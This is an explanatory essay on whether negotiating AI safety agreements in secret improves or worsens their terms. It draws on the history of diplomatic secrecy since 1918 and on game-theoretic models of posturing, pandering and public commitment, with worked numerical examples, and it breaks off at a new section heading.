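# Does negotiating AI safety agreements in secret help or hurt their content?

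## What does it mean to negotiate in secret, and what would make an agreement better?

Governments and companies usually negotiate over the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) behind closed doors, meaning that outsiders see the result but not the offers and arguments that led to it. In an open-door negotiation, outsiders can see the offers, drafts or debates as the parties make them. Negotiators say they can trade concessions only in private, while critics say that privacy lets them trade away the public's interests. This dispute is much older than AI, and *Open-door or closed-door?* (Stasavage, 2004) traces it from the national parliaments of the eighteenth century to the European Council of Ministers.

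### Wilson's formula and what became of it

On 8 January 1918 Woodrow Wilson gave Congress fourteen points on which he thought the First World War should end. The first called for "Open covenants [treaties] of peace, openly arrived at" (*Wilson's Fourteen Points*). Earlier in the same address, he said that secret covenants served "the interest of particular governments" and were likely to upset the peace at some unexpected moment (Wilson, 1918, *Fourteen Points Speech to Congress*). Both objections concern how secrecy affects whom a treaty favours and how long its peace lasts.

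Wilson's formula demands that governments publish their treaties and negotiate them in public. He dropped the second demand within months. In June 1918 the Senate rejected a proposal to discuss treaties in public. According to the Dominion's *Secret Diplomacy* (1918), Wilson explained in a letter that negotiations should go on without undue publicity and that governments should publish the completed treaties. People went on arguing about what he had meant. The Spectator's *A Spectator's Notebook* (1946) doubted that "openly" had ever meant "publicly".

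The 1919 Paris peace conference, which produced the Treaty of Versailles, was about as closed as such a meeting can be. *The Peace Negotiations* (Lansing, 1921), an unhappy account by President Wilson's Secretary of State, describes how a Council of Ten gave way in late March to a Council of Four, the leaders of the United States, Britain, France and Italy. These four made the final decisions on most of the treaty's articles and told only the drafting committee what they had decided. Lansing accepted that some confidential interviews were unavoidable, but he objected to running the whole negotiation that way and thought it cost Wilson the confidence of most of the delegates.

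Harold Nicolson, who had also been in Paris in 1919, came to the opposite view when he returned in 1946 to watch a second peace conference, this time with reporters and cameras in the room. Delegates read typed speeches meant for their own voters and passed them to secretaries to hand to the press. Nicolson (1946) wrote in *Marginal Comment* that the real work of compromise moved to hotel bedrooms and lobbies. If he was right, admitting the press had mostly moved the closed talks somewhere less orderly. He thought a conference should always negotiate in secret and make its results public.

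One episode from 1919 can be used to argue for or against secrecy. Over the winter, private interviews with Wilson led Italian delegates to believe he would let Italy have the Adriatic port of Fiume. In April he refused in a statement to the newspapers, and the Italian premier left the peace conference. Nicolson blamed the walk-out on the public appeal, but the Italians had formed their false hopes in private. Memoirs like his can show how secrecy might affect a negotiation, but they are poor evidence of how much it matters.

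The law that followed looks much like Nicolson's rule. The Council of the League of Nations met in secret from the start and withheld its minutes, which The Harvard Crimson's *Lost* (1920) condemned. But under Article 18 of the League's Covenant, no finished treaty bound a member until the League had registered it, and the League's *Treaty series* reached 205 volumes and 4,834 treaties. Article 102 of the United Nations Charter still requires members to register every treaty "as soon as possible", and the UN publishes it, but the penalty is milder. An unregistered treaty binds its parties, but they cannot invoke it before any UN organ, including the International Court of Justice.

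A treaty also can't be registered until it has come into force, under the UN General Assembly's *Registration and Publication of Treaties and International Agreements*, the December 1946 regulations that put Article 102 into effect. The duty to register therefore doesn't cover drafts, offers or failed deals. Even so, a textbook chapter, *Registration and Publication*, counts over 75,000 registered treaties.

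*The Survival of the Secret Treaty* (Donaldson, 2017) shows from foreign ministry archives that secret treaties have nonetheless survived, even in liberal democracies. Ashley Deeks, a law professor writing in the symposium on Donaldson's article, found that many recent ones appear consistent with the legal obligations of the states that made them. But this finding can only cover secret treaties that have come to light, and governments may guard the worst ones best.

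### What the parties hide, and from whom

The philosopher Sissela Bok defines keeping a secret as deliberately blocking information from someone. In *Back Channel Negotiation*, Wanis-St. John (2016) builds a review of research on secret talks around this definition. Calling a negotiation "secret" is therefore not very informative without specifying what the parties hid and from whom. They can hide five things.

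1. **That talks exist.** A back channel is a set of secret official talks that run beside, or replace, the acknowledged ones. Henry Kissinger's private line to the Soviet ambassador, which ran in parallel with the State Department's own negotiations, is the standard case. Companies do something similar. In September 2026 OpenAI revealed that it had been working on safety with its rivals Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, as reported by Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*.
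2. **The mandate**, meaning the negotiator's instructions on what to seek and what to accept. Negotiators hide it from the other side as a matter of course. Wilson hid his from his own. When he sailed home in February 1919, Lansing asked what the peace treaty should contain, and Wilson did not care to discuss it. The Council of Ten gathered data and decided nothing of substance until he came back.
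3. **The offers and drafts.** This is what people usually have in mind when they argue about closed doors.
4. **The record**: minutes, and who proposed or blocked what. The US government tries to publish its main diplomatic papers after 25 or 30 years, but an article in E-International Relations put the series more than 40 years behind events. In the meantime outsiders have the readout, a government's own published summary of a private meeting, in which each side chooses what to leave out.
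5. **The final terms.** The Israeli scholar Aharon Klieman, whose work Wanis-St. John summarises, found that back channels end in public agreements, in public agreements with secret side-agreements, or in accords whose very existence stays hidden.

In a closed-door negotiation, the parties always keep their offers and drafts secret, and usually the mandate and the record of the talks. They may announce that they are meeting, and they publish the terms at the end. An agreement with a secret annex is different and more troubling, because outsiders cannot judge a text they have not seen.

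Secret negotiations also differ in whom they exclude. The negotiators in Paris shut out the public, most of the American commissioners, and the smaller nations at the conference, even though the treaty would bind those nations. Lansing complained that the office staff of Colonel House, Wilson's confidant, knew more about the League negotiations than three of the commissioners did, and that reporters went to House's office for news.

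Legislators are a special case because they often make the final decision on ratification, which is the formal or informal approval of a negotiated text by those the negotiator represents. Wilson hoped for a while to start the League of Nations through a preliminary treaty that would not need the Senate's consent, but his legal advisers told him that no such treaty was possible. The Senate had to vote on the full text and never approved it.

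When companies are at the table, the outsiders include rival firms, which may have to live with rules that their competitors drafted.

Secrecy about compliance is separate from secrecy in negotiation. It concerns whether one party can find out, after signing, if another is keeping its word. Negotiators can meet in secret and agree to a treaty that lets inspectors into every laboratory, while a legislature can debate a law in public and let companies file their safety reports confidentially. We can therefore learn little about one kind of secrecy from evidence about the other.

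### What an AI safety agreement can be

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An agreement about frontier AI therefore applies to a set of models that changes as companies train stronger ones.

An AI safety agreement can be a deal between two states, a multilateral treaty, a code that a public authority writes with companies, or a pact among the companies themselves. The rules on publication apply to some of these much more than to others.

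Article 102 applies to the first two when they are legally binding. States often prefer a non-binding political commitment because it is quicker to make and needs fewer approvals, and the Charter then imposes no requirements on them. The United States and China could settle much about AI this way. American law fills part of the gap, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains. Since Congress amended the Case-Zablocki Act in 2022, the Secretary of State has had to send it the text of any non-binding instrument that is likely to have a significant impact on foreign policy, or that the chair or ranking member of either foreign affairs committee asks about in writing. The State Department must also publish many of these texts, at least every 120 days. A multilateral understanding on the military use of AI has already gone through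 this process.

The Act's exemptions matter more for AI than for most subjects. It exempts non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, which could easily include a deal about AI-assisted cyberattacks. It also appears not to require officials to write down non-binding deals they make orally.

The authority normally publishes the finished text of a code, but outsiders may not learn which company asked for which change. A pact among companies falls under competition law rather than the treaty rules, and a private agreement between rivals to hold back a product is suspect under that law.

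*OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports an interview on 12 September 2026 in which OpenAI's chief executive suggested that a coordinated safety plan might be coming soon. The disclosure of OpenAI's talks with Anthropic and Google followed three days later. Within another week came a lawsuit, which *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes. It alleges that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development and that paying subscribers may have suffered as a result. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, as Yildirim noted. By the end of November OpenAI was negotiating publicly. Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass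 people, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

Negotiating in secret, then, creates a legal risk for companies that it does not create for states. Even an agreement with excellent terms could look like a cartel if nobody outside saw how the companies reached it.

### Five measures of content

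The content of an agreement is what its text requires. A text can be good in one respect and bad in another, so it helps to judge it on five separate measures.

| Measure | The question | A poor result in an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | Did the parties agree, and did those they represent ratify? | No text, or one that a legislature turns down |
| Depth | How much must the parties change what they would have done anyway? | Companies promise to run tests they already run |
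| Precision and checkability | Would two readers agree on what counts as a breach, and could anyone detect one? | "Appropriate" safeguards and no inspection |
| Distribution of gains | Who benefits and who pays, in the room and outside it? | Duties that weigh most on firms that were not invited |
| Durability | Will the agreement outlast a change of government or a new generation of models? | A threshold that loses its meaning in a year |

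Reaching a deal, the first measure, is not always better than failing to, since a shallow agreement can persuade people that somebody has dealt with the problem. Critics of closed-door negotiation focus on distribution. They worry mainly about capture, in which rules favour the industry they should restrain. A captured agreement may still be precise, easy to check and very durable.

Secrecy can make an agreement stronger by one measure and weaker by another, as an invented case shows. Two states want their experts to test each other's frontier models for dangerous abilities. In each country, companies build ten such models a year, sell four to the public and keep six for their own use. If the talks are open, both governments posture for their voters, for reasons the next section covers, and the most they can agree on is ten days of testing for every model. In secret talks, they agree on sixty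 days. But the companies they consult ask for an exemption for models kept in-house, and nobody who would object sees the draft.

The open deal gives each country's models 10 × 10 = 100 days of testing a year, and the closed deal gives them 60 × 4 = 240. By that count secrecy more than doubles the depth of the agreement, but it also leaves six models in ten untested, which favours the companies. The closed deal is much better if a model is most likely to do harm once millions of people can use it, but the open deal is better if the serious accidents start inside the companies, before any release.

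## Why would an audience make negotiators less willing to compromise?

Negotiators posture when they take an uncompromising position to impress their own side, even at the risk of losing a good deal. It isn't obvious why this would impress a public that wants a good deal and knows that stubbornness can lose one. Game theorists have tried to work out when such a public would still push its negotiator into a bad strategy just by watching her.

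### A public that cannot be sure of its representative

*Open-door or closed-door?* models two publics, A and B, negotiating a policy between 0 and 1. A policy of 0.7 is worth 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, so A wants a high number and B wants a low one. Each public sends a representative. One makes a single offer, and the other accepts or refuses it. If the talks fail, each public gets its disagreement payoff, so it won't accept a policy worth less than that.

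A's public doesn't know whose side its representative is on or how well B would do without a deal. With probability *p* she is unbiased and wants what A wants. Otherwise she would rather please B, like an official who hopes for a job at the AI company she is bargaining with. She has a private signal about how well B would do without a deal, but she can't prove to the public what it was. The signal is right with probability *q*, which ranges from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1 (certainty). She cares about the policy and her reputation, meaning the probability that the public puts on her being unbiased.

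A simple set of payoffs is enough to produce Stasavage's main result. Let A get *d* if the talks fail, with *d* below one half. B is equally likely to be weak, in which case it also gets *d* without a deal, or strong, in which case it gets one half. When A's representative makes the offer, she has three options:

- **Tough:** a policy of 1 − *d*. A weak B accepts this and a strong B refuses.
- **Soft:** a policy of one half, which B always accepts.
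- **Sell-out:** a policy of *d*, which gives A no more than it would get from failure and gives B everything else.

With *d* = 0.2, these offers are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. A representative with no information would expect 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 from the tough offer, the same as from the soft offer. Her signal therefore determines which offer she should make. Suppose *q* = 0.8. If the signal points to a weak B, the tough offer is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and she should make it. If it points to a strong B, the tough offer is worth 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and she should make the soft offer.

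### What happens when the doors open

In open negotiations, the public sees its representative's offer but not her signal. Suppose at first that an unbiased representative follows her signal and so makes a soft offer half the time. A biased one always makes the soft offer, because an outright sell-out would expose her. If *p* is 0.6, a public that sees a soft offer should lower its confidence that its representative is unbiased from 0.60 to about 0.43. A tough offer would raise that confidence to 1.

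The unbiased representative can work this out too, so if she cares enough about her reputation, she makes the tough offer even when her signal indicates that B is strong. Only biased representatives would then make soft offers, so a soft offer would reveal bias. The biased representative therefore makes the tough offer as well, if she also cares enough about her reputation.

Both types now make the same offer whatever they know. The talks fail half the time, and the public's confidence stays at 0.60 because the offer gives it no new information. Whenever her signal points to a strong B, the unbiased representative gives up 0.50 − 0.32 = 0.18 in expected policy to avoid looking like a traitor. Nobody has made a mistake, including the public, which was right to find soft offers suspicious.

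In closed negotiations, the public sees the final policy but not who proposed it. A bad result might mean that A's representative betrayed A's interests, or that B's representative made the offer and bargained hard. If this uncertainty protects her enough, the biased representative proposes 0.2. Secrecy also lets the unbiased representative follow her signal, but the public can't give her that freedom without also giving it to the biased one.

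### When the public should want the doors open

The table shows what A's public can expect when its side makes the offer, with *d* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.8.

| | Expected policy for A | Chance of a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Doors open, either type | 0.50 | 50% |
| Doors closed, unbiased | 0.59 | 90% |
| Doors closed, biased | 0.20 | 100% |
| Doors closed, *p* = 0.9 | 0.55 | 91% |
| Doors closed, *p* = 0.6 | 0.43 | 94% |

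The 0.59 is the average of 0.68 (when the signal is "weak") and 0.50 (when it is "strong"). The last two rows are averages across the two types, weighted by their probabilities. For example, 0.6 × 0.59 + 0.4 × 0.20 is about 0.43.

To find the general rule, count only what A gets above *d*. Open doors give it ½ − *d*. A biased representative behind closed doors gives it nothing. An unbiased one gives it (*q* + ½) × (½ − *d*). Closed doors are therefore better for A when *p* × (*q* + ½) is more than 1, and open doors are better when

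*p* < 2 / (2*q* + 1).

At *q* = 0.8 the threshold is about 0.77, so a public that is 90% sure of its representative should let her negotiate in private, and one that is 60% sure should insist on watching. The threshold doesn't depend on the payoff *d*. A public betrayed by its representative ends up no better or worse off than if the negotiation had failed, so changing *d* scales all the gains equally.

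At *q* = 0.5 the threshold is 1, because the representative knows no more about B than the public does. Privacy then protects no useful information and only gives her a chance to sell out. The case for secrecy is strongest at *q* = 1, where she reads B perfectly, but even there the threshold only falls to two thirds. A public that sees more than a one-in-three chance that she is disloyal should therefore choose open negotiations, however well informed she is.

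When *p* = 0.6, defenders and critics of secrecy can both be right about the same talks. Secrecy does very well on the first of the five measures of content, reaching a deal, because it raises the chance of one from 50% to 94%. It also raises the combined payoff of the two publics from 0.85 to 0.98, because failed talks waste value. But B's public gets more than all of that gain. Its payoff rises from 0.35 to about 0.55, while the payoff of A's public falls from 0.50 to 0.43, so A's public has good reason to complain on the measure of who gains.

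Stasavage drew four hypotheses from his model about when each kind of bargaining does better and which actors would want it, and he found that the historical evidence supported them. In the worked case, both representatives want to negotiate in private, the biased one so that she can act against the public's interests and the unbiased one so that she can use what she knows. A request for privacy is therefore weak evidence of whether a representative is biased. Below the threshold, the public should refuse both requests, even though the unbiased representative is right that she could get a better deal in private.

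### Negotiators who differ in skill

*Career Concerns of Bargainers* (Fingleton and Raith, 2005) studies almost the same question and supports closed-door bargaining much more firmly. In its model, a buyer and a seller each send an agent to haggle over a price. All the agents are loyal, but some are better than others at finding out the worst price the other side would accept. Neither the buyer nor the seller knows how good their own agent is, and every agent wants to look skilled.

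A skilled agent uses what she has learned, while an unskilled agent, who has learned nothing, mixes aggressive and soft bids at random to pass for a skilled one. Agents always bargain more aggressively in public than in private, and the outcome is always less efficient. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, an earlier version of the paper, attributes the problem to unskilled agents, who posture to mislead the people they work for and so make delay or a breakdown more likely.

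Negotiating in private is always more efficient here, but it isn't necessarily better for each side. The published article says only that the buyer and seller "may" prefer it.

Replacing the biased representative in the worked example with an unskilled one shows why the answer changes. Her signal is a coin toss, so behind closed doors she can expect 0.50 for A's public whether she is tough or soft, the same as the public gets with the doors open. A skilled representative still gets 0.59 behind closed doors. Closing the doors therefore can't lower what the public expects, however unlikely it is that its representative is skilled. At *p* = 0.6 it would expect about 0.55, instead of the 0.43 it got when the risk was disloyalty.

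Watching a negotiator can stop her from deliberately favouring the other side, but it doesn't make her better informed. An incompetent negotiator makes mistakes in both directions, while a disloyal one's mistakes all favour the other side. People who argue about secret talks often overlook this difference. "Can we trust them?" might mean "do they understand frontier AI models well enough to bargain over them?" or "will they look after the companies?" In these models of negotiation, only the second worry gives the public a reason to demand to watch the talks.

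In practice, it is hard to tell a disloyal negotiator from an unskilled one. An official who accepts a weak testing rule may have misjudged what the companies would accept, or may have wanted to please them. A public that can't tell which problem it has should probably give some weight to Stasavage's threshold, because it stands to lose more from disloyalty than from a lack of skill (0.30 compared with zero in the worked example).

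### Seeing what negotiators do and seeing what comes of it

Both models treat openness as one thing, which the public either has or lacks. Prat (2004), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, separates information about an agent's action from information about its consequence. In his example, an investor can always see a fund manager's return, which is the consequence, and the question is whether she should also see which shares the manager bought, which is the action.

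Suppose that established "blue chip" companies and small technology firms are equally likely to do better this year, and that half of all investment managers are good. A good manager always recognises a technology year but is right only half the time in a blue-chip year. A bad manager is right half the time in either. If an investor sees only the return, a success raises her estimate of the chance that the manager is good from one half to three fifths. The manager therefore does best by following his own judgment, which is right five times in eight on average.

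Suppose the investor can also see which shares a manager picks. If he picks blue chips in what turns out to be a technology year, she knows he is bad, since a good manager would have known. If he picks technology shares in a blue-chip year, she learns nothing about his ability. Technology shares are never worse for his reputation and are sometimes better, so he avoids blue chips even when his signal favors them. All managers then pick technology shares regardless of what they know, and they are right half the time. The investor also learns nothing about which managers are good, although that was why she looked at their shares.

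This only happens when one choice makes an agent look much cleverer than the other. If a good manager could also recognise a blue-chip year at least three times in four, Prat's condition for honest choices would hold, and watching would help the investor. His argument therefore doesn't support secrecy in every case. The promise not to look is also hard to keep, because once the agent has chosen honestly, the investor always gains from checking what he did, and she gains most in the cases where she should have promised not to. A negotiator who expects the promise to be broken will act as if someone were watching, so confidentiality has to rest on a rule that is hard to change during the talks.

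Fingleton and Raith's model supports publishing results and hiding bids, because in their closed-door case the buyer and seller see the outcome but not the offers. But Prat (2002), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, an earlier version of his paper, points out that their distinction differs from his, because once one side accepts an offer, everyone can see what it was.

A treaty's text is the negotiators' last and most important action, and its consequences are what happens afterwards, such as whether inspectors get into the laboratories and whether anyone catches cheating. Prat's argument gives a government some reason to keep draft positions private, but only if the public can find out how well the finished agreement works. A government that publishes the text but hides the inspection results does not meet that condition.

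Prat also found that it is safer to let people see an agent's action when they are more likely to see its consequence, because a bad result is then more likely to expose an agent who ignored his signal in order to look clever. He concludes that nobody should reveal an action before its consequences are visible. Sweden has a similar rule, under which citizens can't obtain the working papers behind a public decision until the government has implemented it. On this view, negotiators should eventually publish their drafts and offers.

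In the 2002 version, Prat suggests that the EU's Council has reason to meet in private because citizens find it harder to judge the effects of its policies than those of national ones. The effects of an agreement on frontier AI would be even harder to judge, because success means fewer disasters, and disasters that didn't happen are hard to count. By Prat's logic, this is a reason to give the negotiators more privacy. But a public that can't see an agreement's effects also finds it harder to tell whether its negotiators have betrayed its interests, and if it doubts their loyalty, Stasavage's model supports giving them less privacy. Prat's expert also has no preference about what he chooses, and both versions of the paper leave open whether the results carry over to experts who do.

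Even openness about consequences can do harm. Fox and Van Weelden showed in *Costly transparency* that an expert whose results are visible may become more likely to choose the option most likely to be right, which is bad when one kind of error does far more harm than the other. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. An official who cares about her record of correct calls will approve it because she'll look wise 19 times in 20, even though the public might much rather she held it back.

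### Pandering

Prat's fund managers do what the investor expects a clever manager to do. Economists often call this pandering, which means doing or saying what the audience already thinks a good agent would. Posturing in a negotiation can be a form of pandering to an audience that thinks a good negotiator would be tough. A public desperate for a deal might instead lead its negotiator to concede too much.

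Recent theory supports the idea that an audience can push people either towards or away from moderate positions. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), uninformed experts shift their reports towards moderate positions because the person judging them is likely to find those more plausible. *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* (2024) describes the reverse, which it calls anti-pandering, in which politicians competing for office move apart to win over a voter whose views they already know. Negotiating in public therefore pushes negotiators towards whatever their audience rewards, which is not always a tougher position.

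An audience's effect can also depend on whether it knows who said what. *Anonymous Accountability* (2026) describes earlier research on biased experts who care about their reputations. Adding a second expert had opposite effects on truthfulness, depending on whether the audience could identify each expert's contribution or only the joint one. Publishing a delegation's single position creates different incentives from publishing minutes with names.

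### How well the models survive contact with real talks

Real negotiations break most of the assumptions above. For example, Stasavage's model allows only one take-it-or-leave-it offer, while diplomats go back and forth for months. *Open- versus closed-door negotiations* (Perry and Samuelson, 1994) models repeated offers between two negotiators, one of whom represents a constituency that must approve any final deal. With open doors, the constituents can also end the talks after the other side has refused an offer. A learning effect makes refusing more attractive to the other side, but the threat that the constituents will walk out makes it less attractive. The threat has the larger effect, so the other side refuses less often and the constituency's negotiator asks for more.

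In Stasavage's model, a negotiator's toughness in public is partly a show, and it causes half the talks to fail. In Perry and Samuelson's, it partly strengthens her position, because the other side has good reason to give way, much as it might when a leader has made a public pledge. An observer who sees a negotiator harden her position in public can't tell from that alone which is happening.

The models also have only one issue, so whatever A gains, B loses. They leave out trades of a concession on one issue for a concession on another, which are the main reason negotiators give for needing privacy. A government might accept foreign inspectors in return for access to advanced chips. In open talks, opponents might well see only one half of that deal, and either half alone would look like a defeat. The models therefore probably understate the case for privacy. But privacy doesn't guarantee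 that negotiators will find these trades. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), reviewing older research, notes that negotiators often treat issues as zero-sum even when they aren't.

Secrecy can change what gets agreed even if some details leak. Malis and Smith (2021) modelled a leader who bargains with a foreign power while a domestic challenger watches. If the challenger can see everything, the leader prefers not to bargain, because the outcome might make him look bad. If the talks are private, the challenger sees only whether a diplomatic visit takes place, and sometimes learns how much the leader conceded. That is private enough for the leader and the foreign power to trade favours, which always benefits the foreign power.

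The risk of a leak would also change how both of Stasavage's representatives behave. It should make the biased one more careful about betraying the public's interests. It should also worry the unbiased one, because the public would see a leaked soft offer without the private information that justified it, and the offer would look just as suspicious as one made in public. Whether leaks help the public then depends on which representative the risk affects more. The public would also see only what the leaker chose to release.

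Open meetings don't guarantee that negotiations stay public, as Nicolson complained in 1946. When the EU's Council opened its meetings to the public, its negotiators had reason to discuss sensitive subjects during informal breaks instead, according to *Negotiating with your mouth full*. The public may then lose the protection of open meetings without gaining the efficiency of closed ones.

The assumption that matters most for AI is that nobody else is affected or taking part. The United States could be bargaining with China over frontier models, with its allies over a common standard and with its own companies over testing, all at the same time. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, analysed a player in roughly this position, who bargains with two opponents at once while everyone can see every concession. In a two-sided negotiation, a reputation for toughness helps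 because the opponent gives in sooner. With two opponents watching, it may not help, because if she yields to one, the other immediately learns that she is willing to yield.

The extra audience matters when one of the two opponents starts with the strongest reputation for toughness of the three players. The central player then never does better than she would in two separate negotiations, and sometimes does worse. The stronger opponent also loses, while the weaker one can gain. This gives a government in the middle a reason to hide its offers to one party from the others. It may also have to hide the deal itself, because when Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser let the second opponent see only that a deal had been reached, and not who had given way, the central player could still be forced to concede immediately.

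An agreement may also harm third parties that had no part in making it. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* argues that private settlement talks at the World Trade Organization let governments make deals that harm other countries. In Stasavage's model, secrecy can only hurt the publics whose representatives are negotiating. A smaller AI company or a country with no frontier developer has no representative in the talks, loyal or not, so its chance of a fair result doesn't depend on *p*.

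A laboratory experiment gives this concern some support. In *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman let subjects choose between public and private messages. When subjects had to compete for a share, they used private messages to seek favours from whoever held power and to make back-room deals. When they didn't have to compete, they chose to talk in public and divided the money more equally. When Agranov and Tergiman made all messages public in the competitive version, subjects competed less and the shares became more equal. The subjects had no voters to impress, though, so the experiment measures the benefit of public messages without the posturing that an audience is supposed to cause.

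## When does going public strengthen a negotiator's hand?

An audience at home can keep a negotiator from making deals she should make, but she can also use it against the other side. If her voters would reject a weak deal, the other side must offer more or get no deal. A public statement can make it more believable that voters would reject the deal. It can even turn voters against a weak deal they would otherwise have accepted.

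### How a demanding home side helps and hurts

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) described international bargaining as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with each other and each also has to win ratification at home. A negotiator's win-set is all the deals her home side would approve. A deal has to be in both sides' win-sets, or one side will reject it.

Suppose countries A and B are negotiating over what percentage of B's largest AI data centres A's inspectors may visit. A could get approval at home for 40% or more, and B for anything up to 70%, so any figure from 40% to 70% could pass. If A's legislature insists on at least 60%, only 60% to 70% remains, and any deal will be good for A. If it insists on 75%, no figure can pass in both countries, and A gets no inspections.

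Putnam credited this idea to Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a negotiator's power often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions" and warned that the tactic risks deadlock. American officials used it in the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s. The Secretary of State repeatedly told the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty, and President Carter wrote to their leader that further American concessions could lead the Senate to reject it. The Constitution already required the Senate's approval, so neither man needed to make a public pledge. A negotiator can therefore have this leverage in secret talks, as long as somebody outside them has to approve the result.

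A small win-set also makes a negotiator a less attractive partner, because she may have to break a promise that her home side won't ratify. Putnam calls this involuntary defection. In the mid-1980s, the German government worried that President Reagan would be politically unable to keep any promise to cut the US budget deficit, however sincere. A partner with such doubts will ask for more in return.

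Ideally, a negotiator convinces the other side that this deal will pass at home but a slightly worse one would fail. Carter managed this before the Bonn economic summit of 1978. He sent a leading senator to Bonn and discussed his political problems privately with the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt. Schmidt came away believing that Carter couldn't lift price controls on American oil immediately but could do it by 1981, which is what happened.

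Going public can change the win-set, the range of deals that could win approval at home. Putnam argued that publicity often draws in groups that would lose little if the talks failed, so fewer deals can pass, and he thought this was one reason diplomats value secrecy. Woodrow Wilson took the opposite view in 1919 and toured the United States to rally a wider public behind the Versailles treaty, but the Senate rejected it. A leader who denounces the other side to show resolve may also be unable to calm her own supporters later.

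A negotiator who publicly rules out an option can lose a deal that would have been ratified, even if many people at home dislike that option. Suppose 45% of A's legislators would accept inspections but not a limit on computing power, 45% would accept the limit but not inspections, and 10% would accept either. Either deal would pass with 55% of the vote. If the negotiator has vowed never to accept a limit on computing power, she has given up a deal that her legislature would have ratified.

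### When both sides make pledges

Leventoğlu and Tarar (2005), in *Pre-negotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, modelled negotiators who commit themselves by making public demands before they bargain. The demands bind them through audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down from a public statement. A public demand gives a negotiator leverage if backing down would hurt her more than it would hurt her opponent. When it would hurt both about equally, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by making a public demand whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither made one.

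In the data centre talks, suppose A's leader vows to get at least 65 and B's leader vows to allow no more than 50. Every figure from 40 to 70 was possible before they spoke, but no figure now satisfies both vows. They can only make a deal if at least one of them breaks a vow and incurs an audience cost.

How much that matters depends on the size of the audience costs. In this example, each leader loses a quarter of a point for every point by which the deal misses the vow, and they settle halfway between the lowest figure A's leader can accept and the highest B's can. Her vow raises her minimum from 40 to 45. At 45 she is 20 points short of her vow and loses 5 points, which cancels her gain from getting 45 instead of 40. His vow lowers his maximum from 70 to 66 in the same way. The table shows each leader's gain compared with no deal, after audience costs.

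| Who makes a vow | Figure agreed | Gain for A's leader | Gain for B's leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 55 | 15 | 15 |
| Only A's leader | 57.5 | 15.6 | 12.5 |
| Only B's leader | 53 | 13 | 16.3 |
| Both | 55.5 | 13.1 | 13.1 |

Each leader gains from making a pledge whether or not the other does, so both make one, and each ends up with 13.1 instead of 15. The pledges mostly cancel out, so the text of the agreement hardly changes, but both leaders lose support at home because of them. Leventoğlu and Tarar saw this as a reason to negotiate in secret, which can help both sides avoid making such pledges.

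If A's voters are instead so unforgiving that she would never sign for less than 65, while B's leader still loses only a quarter of a point, they settle at 65.5. She gains 25.5 and he gains 0.6, less than the 2.5 he would have gained by making no vow. If neither leader could survive breaking a vow, two vows would mean no deal. The first to make one would then have the advantage, because the other would do better to keep quiet and accept a poor deal than to make a second vow and get none.

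It therefore matters a great deal whether the United States and China face similar audience costs. Schelling thought that an entrenched dictatorship would find it harder than a democracy to cite pressure at home, which would give American negotiators an advantage. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) tested whether people in a threatened country see such a difference. In October 2025 the researchers asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a country threatening a US military base and then doing nothing. Respondents were 28.6 percentage points less likely to think that this country's people approved of their leader than to think so of a country that had made no threat. The drop was 27 points for a democracy and 30 for a dictatorship, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

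If officials think the same way, Washington and Beijing are closer to the prisoner's dilemma than to the lopsided case. But the respondents were ordinary Americans, and a leader can be unpopular for making a threat as well as for dropping it. An audience cost also gives no leverage over an opponent who doesn't notice it, and Takei and colleagues cite historical research which found that Nikita Khrushchev paid little attention to American domestic politics when President Kennedy threatened him on television in 1962.

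### A home side that can walk out

A public pledge strengthens a leader's hand only if her public would punish her for breaking it. In *Open- versus closed-door negotiations*, the public has more power than this because it can end open talks midway.

A simplified case shows why this makes the other side less willing to refuse an offer. B's leader would still go up to 70, but he thinks A's public is equally likely to be eager and ratify 45, or wary and insist on 55. A's negotiator makes an offer, and if B's leader refuses it, he can make one final counter-offer.

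In secret talks, a counter-offer of 55 would certainly pass and leave him 15 points better off than no deal. A counter-offer of 45 would leave him 25 points better off but pass only half the time, for an average gain of 12.5 points. He would choose 55, so he'll accept any first offer up to 55.

When the talks are open, A's public sees the other negotiator refuse the first offer. A wary public expects a low counter-offer and ends the talks, while an eager one stays. If it stays, he learns that it will accept 45 (the learning effect). But half the time the talks end (the termination effect), so refusing is now worth only 12.5 to him. He will therefore accept a first offer of up to 57.5, and A's negotiator can ask for more.

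The termination effect is larger here because he could have taken the same gamble behind closed doors by offering 45. The information he gets from an open refusal is worth no more than that gamble, and he has lost the safer choice of offering 55. If he were more than 60% sure that the public was eager, he would gamble anyway, and opening the doors wouldn't help A.

This advantage depends on the public having the power to stop the talks. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* describes talks that the public can watch but not stop, where openness leads only to posturing. A government that broadcast its AI talks but gave no one at home the power to stop them could easily encourage posturing without gaining any leverage.

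### Why would anyone believe a private offer?

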